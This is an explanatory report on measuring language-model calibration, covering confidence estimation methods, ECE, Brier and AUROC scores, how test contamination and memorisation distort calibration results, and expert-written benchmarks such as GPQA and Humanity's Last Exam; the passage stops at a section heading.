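# Testing language model calibration with questions the model has not memorised

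## What does a calibration test measure, and what must its questions be like?

Calibration is the match between how confident a forecaster is and how often that forecaster is right. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, and it rains on 70% of them, the forecasts are calibrated. The same standard applies to a language model, a program that produces text by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). When a calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right.

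In a calibration test, a model answers a set of questions, and the tester records a confidence for each answer, marks the answer right or wrong, and compares the confidences with the marks. Most existing benchmarks already supply the marks, but developers seldom publish the comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. The report on the older GPT-4 did include some calibration figures.

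A benchmark is a poor test of calibration if the model has memorised the questions or can answer them easily, because the model then makes few errors against which to check its confidence.

### Four sources of confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to prompt it for an answer and a probability that the answer is right. This works on any model, including those that outsiders can reach only through a chat interface, but the probabilities are coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models and found that, on one question set, ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers. For reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, the share was 61.1%.

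Token probabilities are a second source. On a multiple-choice question, the tester can read the probability the model assigns to the letter of its chosen option. For a longer answer, the tester multiplies the probabilities of all its tokens. That product shrinks as the answer grows, so many researchers take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. A high value means that the text is a likely continuation, but not necessarily a correct one. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) looked at thousands of single-line code completions and found that only 52% of those with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests. Michael and colleagues point out that written-out reasoning causes a further difficulty, because once the working has named option C, the probability of the letter C in the final line mostly reflects the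 working.

A tester can estimate a model's confidence without access to its probabilities by asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and taking the share of samples that give the same answer. With four samples, that share can change only in steps of a quarter. High agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes. A model may also give different answers that are all correct, for example when asked to name an animal that lives in the desert, an example from *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026).

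The last source is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and outputs a probability that the answer is right. It is often a single linear layer. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) describes attaching a probe either after the answer or directly after the question, before the model has written anything. A probe requires access to the model's internals and marked answers to train on.

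These four methods of reading a model's confidence can give different calibration results for the same model. Each result therefore applies only to the model and method tested, and a comparison between two models means little unless both were tested with the same method.

### From confidence to a score

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the N answers into M bins by confidence, computes for each bin $B_m$ the mean confidence and the accuracy (the share right), and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

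$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\bigr|$$

Because of the absolute value, ECE gives the size of the error but not its direction. For direction there is a simpler quantity, which Michael and colleagues take from psychology:

$$overconfidence = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

A negative value means underconfidence. Across all the question sets, the eleven models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 points. A badly calibrated model can have zero overall overconfidence if it is too confident on some groups of answers and not confident enough on others. ECE detects these errors as long as they fall in different bins.

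The Brier score uses no bins. With $c_i$ for the confidence in answer i, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is the mean squared difference:

$$Brier = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. Accuracy is 0.75 in the 0.9 bin, a gap of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy, and 0.60 in the 0.6 bin, where there is no gap. Weighting each gap by the bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Mean confidence is 0.78 and overall accuracy is 0.69, so overconfidence is also 0.09. For the Brier score, the 45 right answers at 0.9 each contribute 0.01 and the 15 wrong ones 0.81. The 24 right answers at 0.6 each contribute 0.16 and the 16 wrong ones 0.36. The total is 22.2, which divided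 by 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.222.

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. In the example, one point is on the diagonal at 0.6 and the other is well below it at 0.9. Real diagrams often have this shape. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) plots one for a forecasting model whose stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 and too high above it. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 came true 44% of the time. Estimates from a probe on the same model stayed close to the diagonal throughout, with an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence.

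### Ranking is a separate property

The probe and the stated confidence in that study were almost equally good at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. This ability is discrimination, and its usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as one half, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) writes it:

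$$AUROC = P(C^{+} > C^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C^{+} = C^{-})$$

where $C^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $C^{-}$ that of the wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The forecasting model scored 0.756 and 0.758 by the two methods. In the worked example there are 69 right answers and 31 wrong ones, which make 2,139 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 of them and ties in 1,059, so the AUROC is 0.58.

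AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) warns that a model could rank its answers perfectly without ever stating more than 0.1% confidence. Its AUROC would be 1, but its confidences would be useless as probabilities.

Papers use the word "calibration" loosely. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, call the AUROC "Calibration-AUC", though they state that it measures ranking. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) calls ECE a measure of "absolute" calibration and the AUROC a measure of "relative" calibration, and *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) describes an AUROC below 0.5 as "inverse calibration". From here on, this report uses "calibration" only for the match between confidence and accuracy, and treats the AUROC as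 a measure of discrimination.

### The constant-confidence benchmark

The opposite failure is a confidence that is calibrated and carries no information about individual answers. Let a model be right on a share p of the questions and attach the confidence p to every answer. All answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are equal, so the ECE is zero. Every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. In the Brier score, a share p of the answers contributes $(1-p)^2$ each and a share $1-p$ contributes $p^2$ each:

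$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) calls this pattern "bucket collapse". If a model's confidence is useful, its Brier score should be lower than p(1−p), where p is the fraction of problems the model solves. Spiess and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 solved about 72% of the problems in a set of short programming tasks, which makes p(1−p) about 0.20. They report results as a skill score, the fraction by which a model's Brier score improves on p(1−p), and mention that the German weather service regards a skill score of 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

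The model in the worked example fails this comparison. Its accuracy of 0.69 sets the benchmark at 0.214, slightly better than its own 0.222.

| Confidence on the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as given | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 on every answer | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 and 0.6, after correction | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |

*On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) breaks the Brier score into terms that explain the order of the rows. The score equals a calibration term, minus a resolution term (how far accuracy differs between levels of confidence), plus the fixed quantity p(1−p). In the first row the calibration term is 0.0135 and the resolution term is 0.0054, so the model's overconfidence raises the score by more than its separation of the two groups lowers it. A lower Brier score can thus come from better calibration or better separation,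 and distinguishing the two requires the ECE or a reliability diagram.

Perfect scores are not always possible either. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each, drawing each question's chance of a right answer uniformly from between 0 and 1. A constant confidence of 0.5 got an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. An estimator that reported each question's exact chance still fell short of perfect, with a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, because whether each answer was right still depended on chance.

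### Uncertainty in the model and in the question

That remainder reflects a distinction made throughout the literature between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, and more knowledge would remove it. For example, the answer to "Which city was the capital of Kazakhstan in 1995?" is Almaty, and a model that is 60% sure of it could become surer by training on more text or by looking it up. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the outcome and remains however much the model knows. Any model asked "Will the next toss of this fair coin land heads?" should be 50% confident that it will.

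ECE and the Brier score are calculated the same way whether a model's uncertainty comes from chance or from gaps in its knowledge. A test using coin tosses would check whether the model can report known odds, while a test using capital cities would check whether its confidence reflects what it doesn't know. A model that does well on one test may not do well on the other.

Researchers do not all define aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in the same way. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) considers a learner that has narrowed its hypotheses to two: the outcome is certain to be 1, or it is certain to be 0. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among the remaining hypotheses would call the learner's uncertainty maximal. Others measure it by how many hypotheses remain, and would call it close to zero. Numerical estimates also do not separate the two kinds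 well. In one study the paper reviews, estimates of aleatoric and of epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

Ambiguous questions fit the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty worst. "What is the capital of Georgia?" can refer to the country, whose capital is Tbilisi, or the US state, whose capital is Atlanta. A model may have learned both facts and still be uncertain which answer is wanted. For that reason, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense classify ambiguity as aleatoric uncertainty, as does *Clarify When Necessary* (2023). But aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, and here one clarifying question removes it. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that what counts as reducible depends on whether the system is allowed to request clarification. Goloburda and colleagues treat ambiguous input as a separate source of uncertainty. This is more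 practical for someone building a test, because a model that lacks a fact should look it up or decline to answer, whereas a model given an ambiguous question should request clarification.

### Requirements for a test set

A test set needs enough wrong answers. At 98% accuracy, a model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer has an ECE of only 0.02. A hundred questions would yield only two errors, and the AUROC would depend heavily on those two. With no errors, the AUROC is undefined.

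A calibration test also needs a spread of confidence. If every answer comes with a confidence above 0.95, the test covers only one corner of the reliability diagram and doesn't show how often answers given with a confidence of 0.6 would be right. The spread depends partly on the questions and partly on how confidence is measured. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Harder questions alone would not have corrected this. Probes on the same items had AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8.

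The labels must be reliable, which is harder to achieve for free-form answers than for multiple choice. Exact string matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so testers often have a second language model mark the answers. Ren and colleagues used one such judge that agreed with human ratings of truthfulness 90–95% of the time, but for summaries their automatic rater predicted human ratings with only 71% accuracy. Such errors distort calibration most at the top of the scale. If a judge flips 5% of the marks at random, a model that is right on 95% of the answers it gives at 0.95 confidence will appear to be right on 90.5% of them, and so look overconfident by 4.5 points. At 0.7 confidence, the same judge would make a well-calibrated model look overconfident by 2 points.

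Finally, every bin needs enough items. The standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ answers is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For a bin of 50 answers at 70% accuracy, that is about 6.5 points, so a gap of 10 points between confidence and accuracy could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 525 answers in that bin alone. The errors don't cancel across bins, because ECE adds up absolute gaps. With 50 answers per bin and 70% accuracy in each, a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.05 from sampling noise alone.

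Wider bins hold more answers, but they can hide miscalibration because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin offset each other. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) observed that ECE underestimated miscalibration in this way with the usual 15 bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins grows with the number of questions. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows theoretically that it grows with the cube root of the number of questions. The bias shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes about eight times as many questions. Two ECE values are comparable only if the testers used the same bins and roughly the same number of questions, and a difference of two or three points on a few hundred questions is weak evidence that one model is better calibrated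 than another.

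## What does memorisation do to a calibration score?

A model may answer 98% of a question set correctly because its training covered the subject, or because its training data included the questions themselves. If the data included them, the model's calibration score is a poor guide to how well calibrated it would be on new questions.

Contamination, memorisation and saturation are separate conditions. A test is contaminated when its items, or close copies of them, are in the training data. A model has memorised an item when it reproduces the answer because that item was in its training data, rather than because it can work the answer out. A test is saturated when models get almost everything right, whether or not they memorised the answers.

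Each can occur without the others. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) searched two training corpora for the items of 13 common benchmarks. Up to about half of the items in COPA and SIQA, two sets of common-sense questions, overlapped with training text, but the overlap made no measurable difference to any model's accuracy. Models can also forget test items they saw early in training. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted test items into only the first quarter of a model's training, and the finished model had not memorised them. A strong model would saturate a set of newly written school arithmetic problems without having seen any of them.

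A tester with access to the training text can establish contamination by searching it for the test items. Memorisation is harder to show, because the ideal evidence is a second model trained the same way but without those items. An easier check is to reword the questions and see whether accuracy falls. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) applied this check to models with known contamination, measuring the gap in accuracy between the original and reworded questions and subtracting the gap their clean base model already showed. Models fine-tuned on the test items did better on the original wording by 0.187 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.146 across models. Those fine-tuned only on the legitimate training questions showed almost no gap (−0.012). The check failed for models trained on a reworded copy of the test, whose gap was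 −0.091.

A tester can check for saturation by asking new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If accuracy stays near 100%, the model can do the task and the tester needs harder questions.

### Dilution

Suppose a model has memorised 90 of 100 questions. It answers these with confidence 1 and gets them all right. The other 10 are new to it, and it answers them with confidence 0.8 and gets 5 right. The memorised bin has no gap and the other has a gap of 0.30, so

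$$ECE = 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.03$$

In general, if a share m of the items is memorised and perfectly calibrated in a bin of its own, and the gap on new items is g, the ECE is (1 − m)g. The other scores improve as well:

| | All 100 questions | The 10 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.034 | 0.34 |
| Brier score of a constant confidence, p(1−p) | 0.0475 | 0.25 |
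| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The AUROC is the most misleading figure here. The model gives the same confidence to every new question, so its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones on those questions. The AUROC is still 0.97 on the full set because every wrong answer is on a new question and most right answers are on memorised ones. The Brier score is better than the constant-confidence benchmark on the full set but worse on the new questions.

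A reliability diagram would still show the problem, as a point at confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.5. But that point is based on 10 answers, so its standard error is about 16 percentage points, and a tester could easily dismiss it as noise.

### Cancellation

Now suppose that half the questions are memorised and half are new, and the model answers all of them with confidence 0.8. It gets every memorised question right and half of the new ones. All the answers fall in one bin, whose accuracy is 0.75, so the ECE is 0.05. But the model is underconfident by 0.20 on the memorised questions and overconfident by 0.30 on the new ones.

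With a memorised share m, the bin's accuracy is m + 0.5(1 − m), and confidence minus accuracy is 0.3 − 0.5m. At m = 0.6 the gap disappears and the model looks perfectly calibrated. Above that it looks underconfident, although it is still just as overconfident on new questions. The reliability diagram doesn't show this in this case, because memorised and new questions sit at the same point on it. Only outside information about which items the model has memorised can separate them.

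Dilution occurs when confidence rises on memorised items, and cancellation when it does not. Token probabilities do rise, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes detection methods that use this by looking for answers to which a model assigns unusually high probability. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. It then estimated the lowest test-set loss that more training and larger models could reach. The estimate fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. If the loss is in nats per token, as is usual, the typical token probability rose from about 0.03 to 0.97.

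Stated confidence may behave differently from token probabilities. Small instruction-tuned models state high confidence that barely varies, so they would probably give memorised and new items similar numbers. Cancellation is therefore the more likely distortion for these models' stated confidence, and dilution is more likely for token probabilities, though this is an inference from how the two kinds of confidence generally behave.

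### The hard-easy effect

Memorisation also makes a test easier, and calibration scores depend on difficulty. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect, and language models show it too. Much of it follows from simple arithmetic whenever confidence tracks accuracy only weakly. Suppose a model's mean confidence on a test depends on its accuracy there as follows:

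$$\text{confidence} = 0.4 + 0.5 \times \text{accuracy}$$

Overconfidence is then 0.4 − 0.5 × accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the model's mean confidence is 0.85, so it is underconfident by 0.05. At 20% accuracy, its mean confidence is 0.50, so it is overconfident by 0.30. The gap is zero at 80% accuracy. Any line with a slope below 1 gives overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones, provided it crosses the line of perfect calibration within the tests' range of accuracy.

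A model can have a slope below 1 without being biased. Suppose half the questions in a set are easy (accuracy 0.9), half are hard (accuracy 0.5), and the model classifies 75% of each kind correctly. Three quarters of the questions it classifies as easy are easy, so it answers 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80% of them correctly. It answers 60% of those it classifies as hard correctly. If it states these two figures as its confidences, its ECE on the whole set is zero. But its mean confidence on the easy questions is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, which is 0.15 too low, and on the hard questions it is 0.65, which is 0.15 too high. A tester who used only the hard questions would report that the model is overconfident.

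Calibration scores from tests of different difficulty are therefore not directly comparable. If memorisation raised a model's accuracy on a test from 0.50 to 0.85, and its confidence followed the line above, its measured overconfidence would fall from 0.15 to −0.025 with no change in how it estimates whether its answers are correct. The same problem arises when two models take the same test and one is much more accurate. It is fairer to compare models on tests where their accuracy is similar, or at least to report accuracy beside the gap.

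The hard-easy effect does not depend on memorisation. Michael and colleagues checked this on LifeEval, a set of 751 questions based on American actuarial tables that many models have probably seen in training. They searched the models' written reasoning for signs of familiarity with the tables, then repeated the analysis on the 4,188 of 8,261 responses in which they found none. The overconfidence and the hard-easy effect both remained. This check cannot detect when a model recalls a figure without mentioning its source.

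### Memorised training data and confidence on new questions

Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, found evidence that memorisation changes a model's confidence on new questions, contrary to what the examples so far have assumed. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 100,000 maths problems with worked solutions from the MetaMathQA training set, and compared the model after 3 passes through the data with the model after 10.

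The two checkpoints had almost the same accuracy on the test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems: 75.6% after 3 passes and 76.4% after 10. But the ECE rose from 0.145 to 0.204, and after 10 passes most answers had a confidence above 0.9. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the later checkpoint.

The model had memorised its training solutions, not the test items, so this experiment does not measure the effect of contamination. Ruan and colleagues attribute the result to fine-tuning, which at each step raises the probability of the next token in the reference solution and lowers that of every alternative, including tokens that would begin an equally valid solution. After many passes, the alternatives have almost no probability. The model can still find right answers to new problems, but it assigns a high probability to whichever solution it writes.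 Its samples also became less varied, so confidence estimated from agreement among samples would probably have risen too, although Ruan and colleagues did not measure it.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The ECE figures come from one pair of checkpoints of one model, and the confidence is the average token probability over the whole written solution, not just the final answer. Ruan and colleagues do not say which questions they used to calculate the ECE, though their nearby comparisons use the GSM8K test. They also sampled the answers for the ECE with a particular randomness setting, so the accuracies above may not describe exactly the same answers.

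If test contamination has the same side effect, it makes a model more overconfident on new questions while making that overconfidence harder to detect. In the dilution example, suppose memorisation raised the model's confidence on new questions from 0.8 to 0.9. The gap on those questions would grow from 0.30 to 0.40, but the ECE of the whole test would rise only from 0.03 to 0.04.

*Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) points to a different effect on items that have not leaked. It compares models trained with and without sentences from a speech recognition test. Contamination raised the probability of the leaked sentences and lowered that of similar sentences that had not leaked. These are probabilities of whole sentences rather than answers, so they do not show whether confidence in an answer would rise or fall.

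### How contaminated are the usual question sets?

The size of these distortions depends on how many test items a model has memorised, and published contamination rates are only a rough guide to that number. Singh and colleagues mostly measured the longest unbroken match between an item and the training text, with a minimum of eight tokens. They counted the item as contaminated if the match made up more than a certain share of the item's length. For each model and benchmark, they chose the share that gave the statistically clearest difference between accuracy on the whole benchmark and accuracy on its clean items.

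By this standard, 8 of the 13 benchmarks had on average more than half of their items contaminated in the training corpus of Meta's 2023 Llama 1 models. In the Pile, the corpus behind the Pythia models, four benchmarks had around half or more of their items contaminated. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, were substantially contaminated in both corpora. Singh and colleagues estimated that contamination raised the largest Llama 1 model's accuracy on MMLU by at least 10 points. On TriviaQA, the larger Llama models gained less than the smaller ones, probably because they already did well without contamination.

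For MMLU and the Llama models, the threshold was only 8 or 9% of an item's length, which a short shared phrase could exceed, so these rates do not mean that the models had seen half the questions word for word. The estimated gains are also correlations, and could arise partly because items that share phrases with the web are easier. Developers' own checks were usually stricter. According to Singh and colleagues' overview, OpenAI looked for three random 50-character strings from each item and reported rates of 0.6 to 3.4% for GPT-4 on a group of benchmarks that included MMLU. The definition accounts for only part of the gap between these figures, because the training data differed too.

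Later audits have had to work without the training data because developers of leading models rarely publish it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* searched the web for the text of MMLU questions, compared accuracy on original and reworded questions, and tested whether models could fill in masked parts of the questions. Finding a question on the web shows only that a model could have seen it.

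Keeping only the clean items does not always solve the problem either. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (2024) fine-tuned models on one half of each benchmark and tested them on both halves. With five copies of the leaked half in the training data, accuracy rose by 43% on the leaked items and by 11% on the others. MMLU was the only benchmark with no rise on the unleaked half, perhaps because each of its questions requires specific knowledge.

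### Correcting a contaminated score

The Hubble models let researchers measure memorisation directly. Each pair consists of a standard model and a perturbed model, which had the same training except for extra text that Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted. The extra text includes items from MMLU and several other benchmarks. The researchers assigned each item at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, after removing documents that already contained it. The models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens.

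On some test sets, the perturbed models began to memorise items after training on a single copy. Larger models needed fewer copies, and models trained on more text needed more. Unlike the fine-tuned models in the 2024 experiment, the Hubble models did not reliably improve on unseen items from the same benchmark. On WinoGrande, a set of sentences in which the model must choose the right word for a blank, they did worse on near-copies of memorised items than on items they had never seen.

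Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers insert some test items at known rates into the training data of ordinary models. The developer can then learn, from items whose status is known, how to turn a simple statistic such as the model's loss on an item into a probability $q_i$ that item i is contaminated. With $y_i$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected accuracy gives less weight to items that are probably contaminated:

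$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_i (1-q_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i (1-q_i)}$$

A fuller version also uses $r_i$, the chance that the model would have answered item i correctly without contamination, which they estimate from a different model's answers. It replaces each $y_i$ with a mixture:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl[q_i r_i + (1-q_i)\,y_i\bigr]$$

They tested both formulas on simulated MMLU tests of 500 items, 30% of them contaminated, and treated the standard Hubble model's accuracy as the true accuracy. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points when the contaminated items had 64 or 256 copies.

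| Contaminated items | No correction | Weighting only | Weighting and estimated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard ones | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The correction works well when contamination is random and heavy, but it does harm when only easy items leak, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway. The method needs as few as 10 inserted examples for the weights, but it also needs the developer's cooperation. The simulations cover only exact copies, and the statistics can hardly detect an item that appeared once.

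The proposal corrects accuracy. When Wei and colleagues write about calibration, they mean the reliability of the probabilities $q_i$ and $r_i$, not the confidence of the model under test. The weights could in principle also correct ECE, by replacing the counts in each bin with sums of $1 - q_i$. In the cancellation example, suppose that $q_i$ is 0.9 for every memorised item and 0.1 for every new one. The bin's weighted accuracy is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the gap is 0.25, much closer to the true gap of 0.30 than the uncorrected 0.05.

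Extending the fuller formula is harder because it would require knowing how confident the model would have been in each contaminated item if it had never seen that item, and $r_i$ does not provide this. Weighting alone is not enough when hard items are more likely to leak. The clean items are then easier than the full test, so the model looks less overconfident on them because of the hard-easy effect.

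### Calibration before and after contamination

No well-known study appears to have measured a model's ECE before and after deliberately contaminating the model with the test items. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) contaminated models deliberately, but it measured the rise in accuracy, the share of originally right answers that stayed right, and the models' perplexity on unrelated text, which hardly changed.

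*Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) comes closer, because it looks at probabilities as well as accuracy. It tries to undo contamination on multiple-choice questions, then compares the repaired model's option probabilities with those of an uncontaminated model on each question. It finds memorised items with an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. The ensemble helps distinguish hard questions that a model has memorised from easy ones, even though the model has a low loss on both. The repaired probabilities were substantially closer to the clean model's than those obtained by rewording the questions or reordering the options. A repair that matched the clean model exactly would also restore its calibration, at least for confidence read from option probabilities. A partial match might not, because small errors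 in the same direction on every question can produce a calibration gap.

The Hubble models could supply the missing measurement. A tester could calculate ECE from option probabilities for the standard and perturbed models of a pair, separately for items with 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 copies. The inserted items would show whether confidence rises as fast as accuracy when a model memorises, which would distinguish dilution from cancellation. The items with no copies would show whether contamination changes confidence on questions that never leaked. Stated confidence would need a different experiment, because the Hubble models were not trained to follow instructions and are unlikely to report a meaningful percentage.

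## Can new, private or future questions keep a test unmemorised?

The simplest defence against memorisation is to use questions that were not in the model's training data. A tester can pay experts to write new ones, keep a set secret, or ask about events that happened after training ended. All three methods work at first, but they differ in cost and in how long the protection lasts.

### Hard questions written by experts

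GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues introduced in November 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA Diamond, its most widely used part, contains the 198 hardest. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), the specialists earned about $100 an hour for writing and checking questions, and skilled non-experts with full web access spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each one. If each question took three hours of paid expert time, the set would have cost about $134,000.

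The GPQA Diamond questions did not stay hard for language models for long. Steel.dev's public leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond*, lists scores of about 69% for human experts and about 87% for OpenAI's o3. By April 2026 the best models scored about 92%. A model with that score gets about 16 of the 198 questions wrong, too few to show how its accuracy varies with its confidence.

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam, a larger and harder set, because models had passed 90% on older tests such as MMLU (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). Nearly 1,000 contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes. They submitted over 70,000 questions, the models used as a filter failed about 13,000 of them, and expert reviewers then chose the best, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*. The final public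 set has 2,500 questions, and the organisers keep a further set private.

The test measures calibration as well as accuracy. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced it, describes prompting each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. It then reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging:

$$RMS = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

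Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so with the same bins the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE. A model with a gap of 0.15 on 60% of its answers and no gap on the rest has an ECE of 0.09 and an RMS error of 0.116.

When the test came out in early 2025, models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. By autumn 2026, the leading model on the Scale leaderboard had 54.8% accuracy and a 39% calibration error. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale's figures for named models as of 1 May 2026. The last column below adds the calibration error a model with the same accuracy would have if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer, which is 100% minus its accuracy.

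| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error (%) | Error if always 100% confident (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 96 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a much lower calibration error than Nova Pro, but its error is only slightly lower than that of a model that is always certain. Most of its advantage over Nova Pro comes from answering more questions correctly. GPT-5.4 Pro's error is 18 points lower than that of a model that is always certain, so it must be less confident, either overall or on at least some of the questions it gets wrong. The clearest comparison is between models of equal accuracy. The second-placed model on the autumn leaderboard has an accuracy of 46.5%, almost the same as Gemini's, and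 a calibration error of 20%. The hard-easy effect cannot explain the difference in error, because both models answered the same questions with almost the same accuracy.

The organisers' selection of questions inflates the calibration errors at launch. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 submitted questions with 70% confidence and gets 700 right. If the organisers keep only the 300 it got wrong, its accuracy on those is zero and it appears overconfident by 70 percentage points. The real filter used several models and allowed some lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, but it biases the results in the same direction. The bias should be weaker for later models, which were not used in the filtering, although they probably share some of the earlier models' mistakes. Some of the improvement since 2025 may therefore come from this weaker bias.

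Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers in the exam and retested several models, running each question five times. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 48.2% on the full set, and its calibration error fell from 56% to 49%. On the revised items alone, its accuracy rose from 19.0% to 48.9% and its calibration error fell from 74% to 45%. Both times the error fell by almost as much as the accuracy rose, as expected if the model's confidence had hardly changed. Much of its apparent overconfidence on the revised items therefore came from the faulty questions and answers.

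Scale Labs treats high calibration error with low accuracy as strong evidence that models make up answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that calibration error does not measure whether a model makes up answers. A model that invents every answer and gives each one 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. A model that is always right but reports 0% confidence each time has an error of 100%.

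In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually updated copy of the exam. The new version replaces some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. This makes the exam harder again, but it uses up private questions, and scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

### Private and unlearnable questions

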